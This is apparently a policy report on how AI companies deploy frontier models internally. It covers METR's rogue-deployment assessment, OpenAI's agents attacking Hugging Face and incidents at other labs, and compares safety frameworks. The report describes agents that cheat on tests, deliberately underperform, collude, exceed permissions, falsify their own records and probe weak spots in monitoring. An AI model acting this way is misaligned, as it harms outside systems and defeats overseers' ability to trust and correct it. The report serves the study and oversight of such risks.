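- **The wrong people control the switch.** Executives who are using a model to gain power will not turn it off.

Knowing who the users are also has limits. If an employee starts an agent that launches twenty more, knowing who the employee is doesn't explain much about what those agents do. Employees can also create risks by accident. Anthropic is building controls to stop staff from unintentionally running agents with weaker protections than the company wants.

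The case for internal use is therefore strongest when a model answers questions for a few employees and can't change anything important. It is much weaker for agents that work for days on the systems used to train and test other models. Anthropic's distinction between reversible and irreversible threats is useful because being able to stop a model is much less reassuring for irreversible ones.

### The dilemma of withholding a model

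A developer that withholds a dangerous model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, prevents the public from misusing it. But the company then has abilities that society lacks, and outsiders can't study the model or prepare for others like it. Delaney and colleagues warn that a wider gap between internal and public models would make internal models more dangerous, less visible and more attractive to thieves.

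Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that some employees at both companies fear some models may be too powerful ever to release. More than two dozen sources told Mills that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast.

How a company should handle a model that is unsafe to release depends on why it is unsafe. If the model would help criminals make weapons, restricting it to vetted employees makes sense. If it tends to escape restrictions or deceive the people in charge of it, keeping it inside the company protects customers but leaves it close to the company's most sensitive systems. A company that considers a model too unreliable to release should therefore hesitate to give it more permissions internally than a customer would have given it.

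Unlike internal use, release lets many more people test the model, helps competitors catch up and reduces the advantage of the few people who had it first. It also gives the same abilities to criminals and hostile governments. If a model is unusually good at designing pathogens, the harm from release seems to outweigh the benefits, because an attack could kill people long before anyone developed a defence. The choice is harder for a model that mainly speeds up AI research, because keeping it secret concentrates power but releasing it could make every developer move faster.

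Developers can partly close the gap without a full release. A limited release like that of Mythos Preview narrows it, but only for partners the company chooses. A developer can also publish what a model can do without releasing it. METR gives the example of an image generator that makes convincing photographs of events that never happened. People who know it exists can be more suspicious of photographs, even if they can't use it.

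Knowing about an ability does not always help people defend themselves, though. A small company that learns that a model is excellent at finding security flaws still can't find the flaws in its own systems. Disclosure can also speed up competition. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that if a developer revealed a large shift of computing power towards internal use, its competitors might feel they had to do the same. They suggest giving such details to regulators or trusted outsiders rather than to the public.

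The dilemma is easier when withholding is temporary. The public got a comparable model, Fable 5, two months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, which gave Anthropic's partners some time to repair software first. A company could withhold much more than this. The developer Safe Superintelligence has said its first product will be a safe superintelligence, and Stix and colleagues infer that it would probably keep every earlier model to itself, including any that others might call AGI. Anthropic has no plan to release Model 2, so the public will get a model as good only when Anthropic or a competitor releases one.

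## What have incidents and outside assessments shown?

Agents inside AI companies have cheated on tasks, ignored restrictions and covered up what they did. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. Where the motive is known, the agents were nearly always trying to finish a task or score better on it. METR, which has examined the internal models of four developers, reported in 2026 that it knew of no agent that had, outside an artificial test, taken drastic steps to gain long-term power.

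### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR published its first Frontier Risk Report in May 2026, covering 16 February to 16 March. METR examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could have started a rogue deployment and kept it running.

METR could read the unedited written reasoning of each company's best internal models, and the companies told it privately how they used and monitored those models. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on which non-public facts it could publish, and then wrote the public report. Most outside evaluations test a single model around the time of its release. METR assessed whole companies because the same model is more dangerous in a company that gives it wide permissions and rarely checks its work.

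METR looked for a motive, the means and an opportunity. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video that quotes the full report at length, explains that the most likely motive is mundane. Agents usually have a limited computing budget, and an agent that takes more than its share is more likely to finish a hard task.

Agents had shown that they would break rules to finish tasks. When one programming task was hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. Another agent was supposed to make a program run faster but tampered with the timer instead. One got hold of an answer key and deliberately submitted a worse answer, reasoning that a perfect score might give it away. In a case closer to a rogue deployment, Opus 4.6 was told to use a particular older model, but the account had run out of credit. It noted that the scorer would check only the results, then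 used a free model it found online.

The 80% figure comes from an unusually hard task, and companies report much less cheating in their own tests. But the tendency has not consistently declined as models improve. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of trials, compared with 7% for its predecessor. METR gave little weight to demonstrations researchers had designed to provoke bad behaviour. It relied more on its own evaluations and on incidents that the companies had published or described to it privately.

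Agents could obtain roughly as much computing power as the employee running them, use it to run more agents on a small scale, and hide this from someone who wasn't looking closely. The best models also completed almost all of METR's software tasks, including some that would take a professional 10 or 20 hours.

Keeping a rogue deployment going is much harder, since the agents would have to avoid any serious mistake for weeks. When agents attempted sabotage in tests, they gave unconvincing justifications and checked on their own work in ways that attracted attention. They also judged strategies poorly. A METR researcher wrote 16 effective and 16 ineffective plans for getting around Anthropic's monitoring, and Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart. Trial and error helps agents with work that is easy to check, but it is of little use to an agent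 hiding from its developer, because the developer may shut it down after its first failure.

The opportunity came from employees, who often gave their agents the same permissions they had themselves. Agents still could not reach some important things, such as model weights at Anthropic and OpenAI, where two people had to approve access. METR thought monitoring agents' written reasoning was likely to work, because the most advanced models still needed to reason in words to do hard tasks. The companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, though its quality varied. A METR researcher who spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed, according to METR (2026).

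METR concluded that agents at the time plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. METR was assessing what agents could have done, and did not report catching any in a rogue deployment of this kind.

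### What the companies could leave out

The four companies could influence the public report but had no right to approve it, and METR calls this lack of approval rights a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. Until a company had approved the use of its private information, it could withdraw without anyone outside learning that it had taken part. It could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned this only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

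METR also left out some unflattering claims of its own that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to the main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It admits that its dependence on good relations with them affected its decisions.

These limits would mostly make the companies look better than they were, so the limits do little to weaken the worrying half of METR's conclusion. The case for small rogue deployments may even be stronger than it looks, because companies removed some details that supported METR's main claims.

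The reassuring half is more open to doubt, because METR could consider only what the companies told it and what it found in its own tests. A company that had seen an unusually stealthy agent could have withheld that information. But METR found the models clumsy when it tested them directly, so this half does not depend entirely on what the companies reported.

Because companies could withdraw silently, outsiders also can't tell whether a fifth one started the process and dropped out. METR's findings apply only to the four that stayed, and readers can't work out which of those was most at risk.

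The report's age is probably now a bigger problem than its redactions. It describes models that the companies have since surpassed, and METR expected agents to become capable of substantially more robust rogue deployments within months. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, but it does not seem to have published a second report by early December.

### The attack on Hugging Face

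In early July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent has to use a particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden string of data, called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access.

About 1,200 of the agents found one another on an unsanctioned message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Roughly 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into systems used by a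 customer of the cloud company Modal and an account at another service that OpenAI did not name.

The agents also did serious damage to OpenAI's own security. By 19 July they had administrator access to a research cluster and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool. In a separate test that day, another internal model, from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, found and used access that earlier agents had left behind, so stopping the first agents would not have ended the danger. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or its products.

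#### Why the agents did it

Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any exercise. Their reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained it and to fail them for cheating. According to Wijk and colleagues, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it, though news reports often described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to a test.

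The agents' effort was pointless, because OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check. They could have submitted the flag and passed.

Many of the agents had an exercise that was impossible to complete honestly. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and that these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. The agents that caused most of the trouble also had a very large reasoning budget. With no honest solution and plenty of time, they tried increasingly risky things.

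Other agents then drew them in further. One agent recognised that it should not harm a real company's systems and paused. It carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authorisation. Some agents refused to join in, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical". But 533 agents were active during the attack and had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, and more than 90% of them soon took part, though some may have done so only briefly.

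Some agents also falsified the record of their own actions. The investigators found this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, all apparently in small experiments. Where agents gave a reason, it was to deceive the scorer rather than people, but the altered record could also mislead a person who read it.

#### Detection and response

OpenAI didn't know that its agents had broken into Hugging Face until a week after the attack, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

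On 19 July, a security alert about unusual activity led OpenAI to investigate its own systems. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and publicly admitted responsibility on 21 July. The people handling the server crash in early July had not known about the message board or understood its importance, although colleagues had noticed it in May.

OpenAI had automated monitors that read the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents and many of its training runs, but it had not applied them to these evaluations. The company now requires such monitoring for all training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It has also begun rewarding models for stopping or asking for help when a task is broken.

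OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have caught the agents and alerted its security team more than a day before they breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, but this is a weak test of the monitoring because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve detection of exactly this kind of behaviour. A different kind of misbehaviour might be harder to catch.

#### A danger that came before release

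About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a safety review done only before release would not have covered it. The harm was caused by a hacking test, which developers run partly to decide which safeguards a model needs before customers can use it.

The other 5% or so were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now available to the public. For these tests, OpenAI had turned off the filters that stop customers from using its models to hack. Wijk and colleagues think the filters would probably have blocked many of the actions. OpenAI later found that running a model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could make it more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same exercises.

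This was technically testing rather than internal deployment, because the agents were not doing OpenAI's work. The distinction made little difference to the risk, since the agents ran on OpenAI's research infrastructure and could attack it from within. The investigators asked whether OpenAI had also deployed the models internally, but the company redacted some details of how it had trained and used the main model.

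#### What the investigators could not examine

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They spoke to nine researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' unedited reasoning. OpenAI did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

OpenAI had deactivated the main model, so the investigators could not question it or rerun the test. They could request data from OpenAI's infrastructure but had no direct access to it. Their agreement with OpenAI concentrated on the attack itself and excluded the following:

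- the earlier incidents during training and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether its planned fixes were adequate
- how the behaviour arose in training, and whether it was part of a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances

The three investigators also had far more material than they could read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, although it was one of the models involved in the attack. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them but were not confident that they would have noticed.

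The outline of the attack is still well supported, because the investigators could trace messages on the board back to the agents that sent them. The evidence about motive is somewhat weaker, since GPT-5.6 Sol may have made the agents' reasons seem more innocent than they were. The explanation of how training produced this behaviour comes only from OpenAI, which says the main model's training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating and for probing the systems around them.

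*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that the investigation at OpenAI and METR's earlier work inside Anthropic both involved few evaluators, lasted a short time and covered a narrow range of activity. The OpenAI investigation is therefore better evidence about what happened in one week of July than about how OpenAI's agents usually behave.

### Incidents at other developers

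OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during hacking tests (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Meta then confirmed a similar incident, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). In September The Wall Street Journal reported three more incidents at Google, which Willison (2026) summarises on his blog.

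| Developer | What its models did | Did they stop on finding that the target was real? | How the incidents became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Entered the systems of three organisations | One of the three models did | Anthropic announced them within a week of finding them |
| Meta | Entered one company's systems and reportedly altered them | Not reported | Meta's statement and a report in The Information |
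| Google | Entered protected systems in three cases | Yes, according to Google | Google had known since July but disclosed them only when a newspaper asked |

Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up run by Irregular, a company that tests models for developers, had left the connection open. The models had therefore not forced their way out of a sealed environment. At first, they mistook the real systems for part of the exercise.

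The models responded differently to signs that they were acting on real systems. Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of a company's data, and continued after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. A newer research model stopped after realising that its target was real.

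Anthropic cautiously suggests that newer models may be behaving better, but three incidents in different tests are very little evidence for this. Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions online in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, so an open connection that nobody knew about can't explain that case.

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By the end of August, it had added two alignment problems to its account of the causes: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

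Anthropic also ran an experiment that supports OpenAI's explanation of its own incident. It trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while the same model misbehaved less before this training. So rewarding a model for cheating on ordinary tasks can make it more willing to do serious harm, at least in a simulation. When Anthropic froze changes to its training environments in April 2026, it found problems in more than 10% of those it was using, including problems that allowed cheating.

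These incidents are less independent than they seem, because Irregular was involved in both Anthropic's and Meta's. They also all took place during hacking tests, in which developers remove safeguards and tell the model to attack something. An agent fixing bugs for an employee isn't told to attack anything, so METR's examples of cheating on programming tasks are more relevant to everyday internal use, even though their consequences were much smaller.

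### Cheating to finish tasks and seeking power

There is good evidence that agents cheat, exceed their permissions and deceive people to finish tasks. METR found that agents routinely did so when facing hard tasks, sometimes egregiously, to complete the task or appear to have completed it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR had not seen an agent take egregious action to gain long-term power.

METR made that statement before the July attack, which might seem to contradict it. The agents collected passwords, administrator rights and control of other people's computers. OpenAI says that some of them turned from their own exercises to looking for access that might be useful to the group.

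But the agents' reasoning was mostly about the scorer. Activity at Hugging Face fell sharply when many of the agents' runs ended and the attack had revealed little that would help them fool the scorer. This is more consistent with agents that wanted power over other systems in order to pass a test than with agents that wanted to keep that power.

It is harder to explain why some agents, to get information for the others, volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own exercise. An agent pursuing only its own score would not do this. Wijk and colleagues describe a general inclination among the agents to help their "peers", and an OpenAI researcher suggested to them that it might come from training agents to work together. So a company can't assume that an agent will do only what serves its own task.

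Whether the intruders wanted a high score or lasting control made little difference to Hugging Face, but it matters more for prevention. Developers can reduce cheating by removing impossible tasks and rewarding agents for admitting failure. Those measures might do nothing about an agent with a long-term goal, which would have a reason to behave well until it had a good chance of success.

Such an agent could also leave no evidence of its goal. In early 2026 this was an unlikely explanation for the lack of known cases, because the agents METR tested were so bad at hiding what they were doing. The explanation will become harder to rule out as agents get better at hiding their actions.

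## What do developers' own safety frameworks require before internal use?

The safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind cover some internal use, but mainly of very capable models, and each company judges for itself whether a model is that capable. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities or risks call for which safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. Developers began writing these policies voluntarily, but some laws now require large developers to publish and follow one.

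### Three frameworks compared

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, and the company has been planning a revision since August 2026. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026. The table describes the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2, April 2025 | 3.4, July 2026 | 3, September 2025 |
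| Does internal use trigger an assessment? | Yes, for agents that are a substantial advance | Yes, if the company relies heavily on a model and gives it wide access | Yes, for large-scale use of models that are very good at AI research |
| At which level do safeguards follow? | "High" ability at hacking, or "Critical" ability in any tracked category | Moderate ability to act alone and deceive, with more at the level of automated research | Ability to greatly speed up or automate AI research |
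| Which safeguards? | Protection against a misaligned model at High, and a halt at Critical until the company has specified safeguards | Monitoring and Risk Reports, then logs of all critical development work | A safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable |
| May the company proceed without them? | Not on paper, but leadership can accept remaining risk | It expects to carry out its own plans but doesn't promise to meet the standard it recommends for the industry | Its own governance body must first accept the safety case |
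| What does it publish? | Results for major deployments, usually at release | Risk Reports, with redactions | Safety reports on models it releases |

OpenAI's thresholds depend on what a model can do. Anthropic's threshold for sabotage also depends on how people use the model, so the same model could cross it at a company that relies on it for most of its engineering but not at one that uses it to draft emails. Anthropic expects this threshold to matter most, in the near term, inside the big AI companies, where models could manipulate the training of their successors and the evidence used to judge whether those successors are safe. A threshold that considers use suits internal deployment better than one based on ability alone, because much of the risk depends on what the model is permitted to do and how it is monitored.

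"Highly relied on" and "extensive access" are hard to measure. A company can score a model on a hacking test before anyone starts using it, but reliance grows gradually, so the model may not cross the threshold on any particular day.

### What OpenAI requires at each level

OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and improving AI itself. A model is at the High level if it significantly increases an existing danger, and at the Critical level if it creates a new kind of danger without precedent. At the High level, OpenAI sets different rules for each ability:

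- For biological and chemical weapons, it requires security controls, but safeguards against misuse only before external deployment.
- For hacking, it requires the same things and also protection against a misaligned model before "large-scale internal deployment". It doesn't define "large-scale".
- For AI self-improvement, it requires only security controls.

Self-improvement strangely has the lightest rule, even though it is the ability developers have most reason to use internally. A model reaches the High level when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. OpenAI treats this level as an early warning, and by then wants to have made significant progress on the security and safety research it will need at the Critical level. Treating High as an early warning makes sense if the main worry is a sudden acceleration in AI research,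 which would come later, but it makes less sense for sabotage, because an agent that does the work of a mid-career engineer can already put a flaw into a training run.

The hacking rule is also ambiguous. OpenAI's list of safeguards includes protection against misalignment without any conditions, but the risk described beside it is hacking ability combined with the ability to act alone for long periods. In the February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI took the narrower reading, under which a model needs the extra safeguards only if it has both abilities.

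To show that a misaligned model couldn't cause severe harm, OpenAI can argue that the model is unable to act alone, that it has good values even in unfamiliar situations, or that it reliably follows instructions. It can also argue that monitors would catch the model or that the model lacks the access it would need. OpenAI may use one or more of these arguments, as long as it covers every plausible route to the harm that it knows of. It suggests ways to test the arguments, such as training a deliberately hostile agent to see whether the monitors notice it.

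But OpenAI describes these tests as illustrations and doesn't set a pass mark. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review from 2025, praises the company for addressing misalignment during internal deployment, which the previous version had barely done. It also says that OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it has to be that its safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

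In May 2026, OpenAI said its security measures included running models in sandboxes with restricted outgoing connections by default. Two months later, its agents got out and attacked Hugging Face. Until then, an argument that relied on containment alone would have looked reasonable.

### How fast is too fast?

OpenAI and Anthropic both have a threshold for models that automate AI research, but they set it at different levels. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

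Anthropic explains the doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient. The combined effect is the same as using nine times as much computing power. At double speed, two years of such progress would happen in one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times. Doubling every researcher's output would not necessarily achieve this, because of Amdahl's law.

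OpenAI's Critical level is much higher than Anthropic's threshold. A model reaches it if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. If a year of progress is a ninefold gain, as in Anthropic's example, five years of progress in one would be a gain of 9 to the power of 5, or about 59,000 times. The comparison is rough because the two companies use different baselines, but a model would clearly reach Anthropic's threshold first.

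The timing also differs. Anthropic counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one, whereas OpenAI calls its speed test a "lagging indicator". If OpenAI relied on that test, its agents could transform its research for months before the strictest rules applied. Its other test, for a superhuman research scientist, is meant to give an earlier warning, but OpenAI does not specify how it would recognise such a scientist.

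Once its models cross the threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical work in its AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats, suspicious behaviour by employees or models, and training that departs from its published principles for Claude. It would also publish its findings and have at least one outside expert review them.

Anthropic goes further in its recommendations for the whole industry, where it proposes that every leading developer at this level should be able to show that even insiders with the most access could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require a usage policy for staff and controls that stop anyone, including the chief executive, from getting around it. Such controls address the danger of a few executives using a secret model to gain power, which most safety rules don't cover because they rely on the people in charge being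 trustworthy. Anthropic has not promised to meet this standard unilaterally.

### Can a company go ahead anyway?

Anthropic's policy was originally firmer. As GovAI notes, the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this commitment with a list of measures it plans to take whatever its competitors do and a list of more ambitious measures for the whole industry.

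Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It says that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Some of Anthropic's commitments apply only if it can be confident that its competitors are keeping to the same standards.

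This is a serious argument against one company pausing the development of better models on its own. It is a weaker argument against controls on internal use, because a company can monitor its agents without stopping work. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the models it monitors. That might hurt a company in a race, but much less than a pause would, and a company that avoids an attack like the one on Hugging Face also avoids weeks of disruption.

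Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own recommended standard for sabotage by models, but it won't guarantee this because models may become better at recognising tests and manipulating the results. According to the company's record of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026), it made explicit in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. The company already had this freedom, and stating it does not create a duty to pause.

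OpenAI's text is stricter. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI has to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. But it may lower its requirements if another developer releases or develops an equally dangerous model without comparable protections. It would have to rigorously confirm this had happened, judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly acknowledge the change. It would also have to remain more protective than the other developer.

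These conditions make sense for release, when anyone can examine a competitor's product, but they would be hard to apply to internal use. OpenAI could rarely confirm how a competitor guards an unreleased model, and outsiders could not easily check OpenAI's claim to be more careful than that competitor.

### OpenAI's first Critical model

OpenAI had to apply its rule for Critical models in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in hacking, and on 1 September it confirmed that the model had. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released Astra two days after the confirmation.

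OpenAI paused some internal work with Astra and began monitoring the model whenever anyone at the company used it with tools. It also required stronger isolation for programs that models had written. It says the changes delayed its research and cost a great deal.

However, this differed somewhat from what the framework had led readers to expect. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. On 18 August, eleven days after it first said Astra might be Critical, it was still promising that update. It also continued development work on Astra that met the new requirements.

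OpenAI could fairly reply that the framework requires a halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and that it did so in August. But this means OpenAI was writing the standard in the same weeks that it had to meet it, with an important product waiting.

The best-known part of the slowdown was a two-week pause in some training after the attack on Hugging Face. The framework's thresholds don't seem to have caused the pause, since GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack, was only at the High level. OpenAI had not monitored the tests that went wrong because it considered other work riskier. So the framework worked tolerably well for the danger it was designed to detect, a jump in ability, but missed one that came from how the company ran its tests.

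OpenAI also checked whether Astra would repeat the attack by giving models the hardest hacking exercises and leaving tempting targets in the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test around an incident it already understood. Astra may have learned to avoid this kind of cheating without becoming more trustworthy in general.

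OpenAI's practices have since gone beyond its formal policy. In late September, its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing any large run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn by trial and error. That would add a check during training, before internal deployment. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and says it is working on a framework to turn the new practices into rules.

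OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages. The priority is to contain the model during research, and to test its alignment and monitor its behaviour closely before and during internal use. Protection against misuse comes at release. This division is much clearer than the one in the 2025 framework, which puts most of its rules for internal use in a table of abilities.

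### Mythos Preview and Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's staff started using Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model than its predecessors, on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 of the company's safety policy took effect the same day, replacing the previous rules. There is no evidence that the timing was deliberate.

Under the previous version of Anthropic's framework, a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher would have crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4. Anthropic would have had to make a positive case that it had identified and reduced the main risks from a misaligned model. On 10 February it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that it was becoming hard to rule out with confidence that a model had done so, and that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like".

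In February, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, even though its rules did not strictly require one. It had promised such reports for every later model that was clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The report concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. Publishing it was a good way to handle an uncertain threshold, because the company did the work without first having to settle whether it was obliged to.

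The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview was similar, because Anthropic ran it without first deciding that the model had crossed a capability threshold. A framework could require the same checks, for hidden abilities, theft of weights and misaligned goals, before any internal use. The review missed the model's worst behaviour, so such a requirement would mainly help catch an obviously dangerous model before thousands of sessions begin. The company would still need monitoring to find the rarer problems.

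Anthropic's August report was much broader and also covered the unreleased Model 2, an important advantage over reports published only at product launches. It concluded that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from most internal misbehaviour. That conclusion describes how well safeguards would work against particular dangers, while the February one describes the overall risk from a single model, so readers can't use the two to work out how much the risk changed in six months.

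Outside review only partly helps with this problem. METR's reviewers had only Anthropic's own report to rely on when they examined its August section on misaligned models. METR had much better access for its October study of AI research at Anthropic, but remained very uncertain how much AI was speeding up the work.

That uncertainty makes any threshold based on the speed of research hard to apply. If experts with private data can't agree on how much AI is accelerating a company's work, the company may not know when AI has doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic's requirement is fairly cautious, because automation need only be a plausible cause of the doubling. Its other test, whether models could replace all of its researchers, may be easier to apply, but a company would presumably notice many dangerous effects before its models got that far.

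### Who decides that a model has crossed the line?

OpenAI bases its thresholds on descriptions of each danger, which its Safety Advisory Group approves. Automated tests provisionally indicate whether a model has reached a threshold. The group can then ask for deeper tests, such as trials by outside experts, or make what OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence.

Developers have to use some judgement when they interpret test results, because a model may pass a test if similar questions were in its training data, or fail if the testers gave it poor tools. OpenAI tries to avoid underestimating a model by testing a version that rarely refuses requests, giving it the best tools available, and treating the result as a minimum. When Astra got a perfect score on a public hacking test, OpenAI suspected that similar questions had been in its training data, so it built a new test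 from 20 newer security flaws.

Companies may use their judgement to avoid expensive safeguards, and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex gives some support to this concern. Astra is evidence against it, since OpenAI put the model in the most dangerous category and delayed parts of its development and release as a result. OpenAI also says it has at times taken the cautious approach of treating models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

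Anthropic concedes that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. It thinks the best arrangement would be for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is good enough. In the meantime, it has given more power to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects most of its board. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request outside reviews of Risk Reports, and it must approve the reviewers the company picks.

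Employees are another possible check. OpenAI's staff can ask for a summary of a model's test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with very sensitive details left out, and can report suspected violations. They may be the only people outside management who can compare the rules with what happens to an unreleased model.

### Rules that wait for a release

Companies time their model testing and reporting partly around product releases. In 2025, OpenAI promised to publish its findings under its safety framework with each major release. A model kept inside the company, like the main one in the Hugging Face attack, has no release to trigger publication.

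OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework only partly fills the gap. Its threshold for harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, is much lower than the Preparedness Framework's. But it covers internal use only "in some cases", and only for the risk that a model gets around oversight. An employee who used an unreleased model to plan an attack would apparently fall outside that part of the policy, though the company has separate measures against insider threats.

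OpenAI also plans to decide every six months whether its reports on its most capable models need updating. It considers an update unnecessary if it expects to release a more capable model within a month, which saves staff from updating a report that will soon be obsolete. However, a developer that releases models every few weeks could nearly always use this exception, even while the old model remains in use inside the company with new permissions. For models under European rules, OpenAI says it will revise a report if connecting the model to its own systems materially increases the risk, which is a better reason for an update than a fixed schedule.

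METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that company frameworks usually specify when to test models, for example during training and before and after deployment. Tests during training help with internal use even if the company runs them to prepare for a release. But they don't show what a model will do once staff give it access to the company's code, so a separate check at that point is valuable.

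The frameworks that the other large developers published in 2025 focus on release to different degrees. Amazon promised not to deploy models above its danger thresholds without appropriate safeguards. xAI required models to meet limits on test scores before deployment, including a limit on how often they lied. Both read most naturally as rules about release. Microsoft promised to pause development as well as deployment if it found a risk it couldn't sufficiently reduce. Meta would not release a model it rated high-risk, and would limit access to a core research team. If the risk was critical, it would stop development. Meta at least recognises that keeping a model private is not enough, because the number of employees who can use it also matters.

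### How easily can companies change the rules?

Companies can rewrite the safety rules they set for themselves. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some changes were clarifications. For instance, readers had noticed that the original threshold for faster AI research could refer to either researchers' output or progress in AI, so Anthropic specified that it meant progress in AI.

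Other changes have made the rules easier to meet. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months. It said longer intervals would avoid rushed tests, which tend to underestimate a model's capabilities. The reason is good and the delay was trivial, but when a developer relaxes a rule after missing a deadline, outsiders can't easily tell whether it did so to improve testing or for its own convenience.

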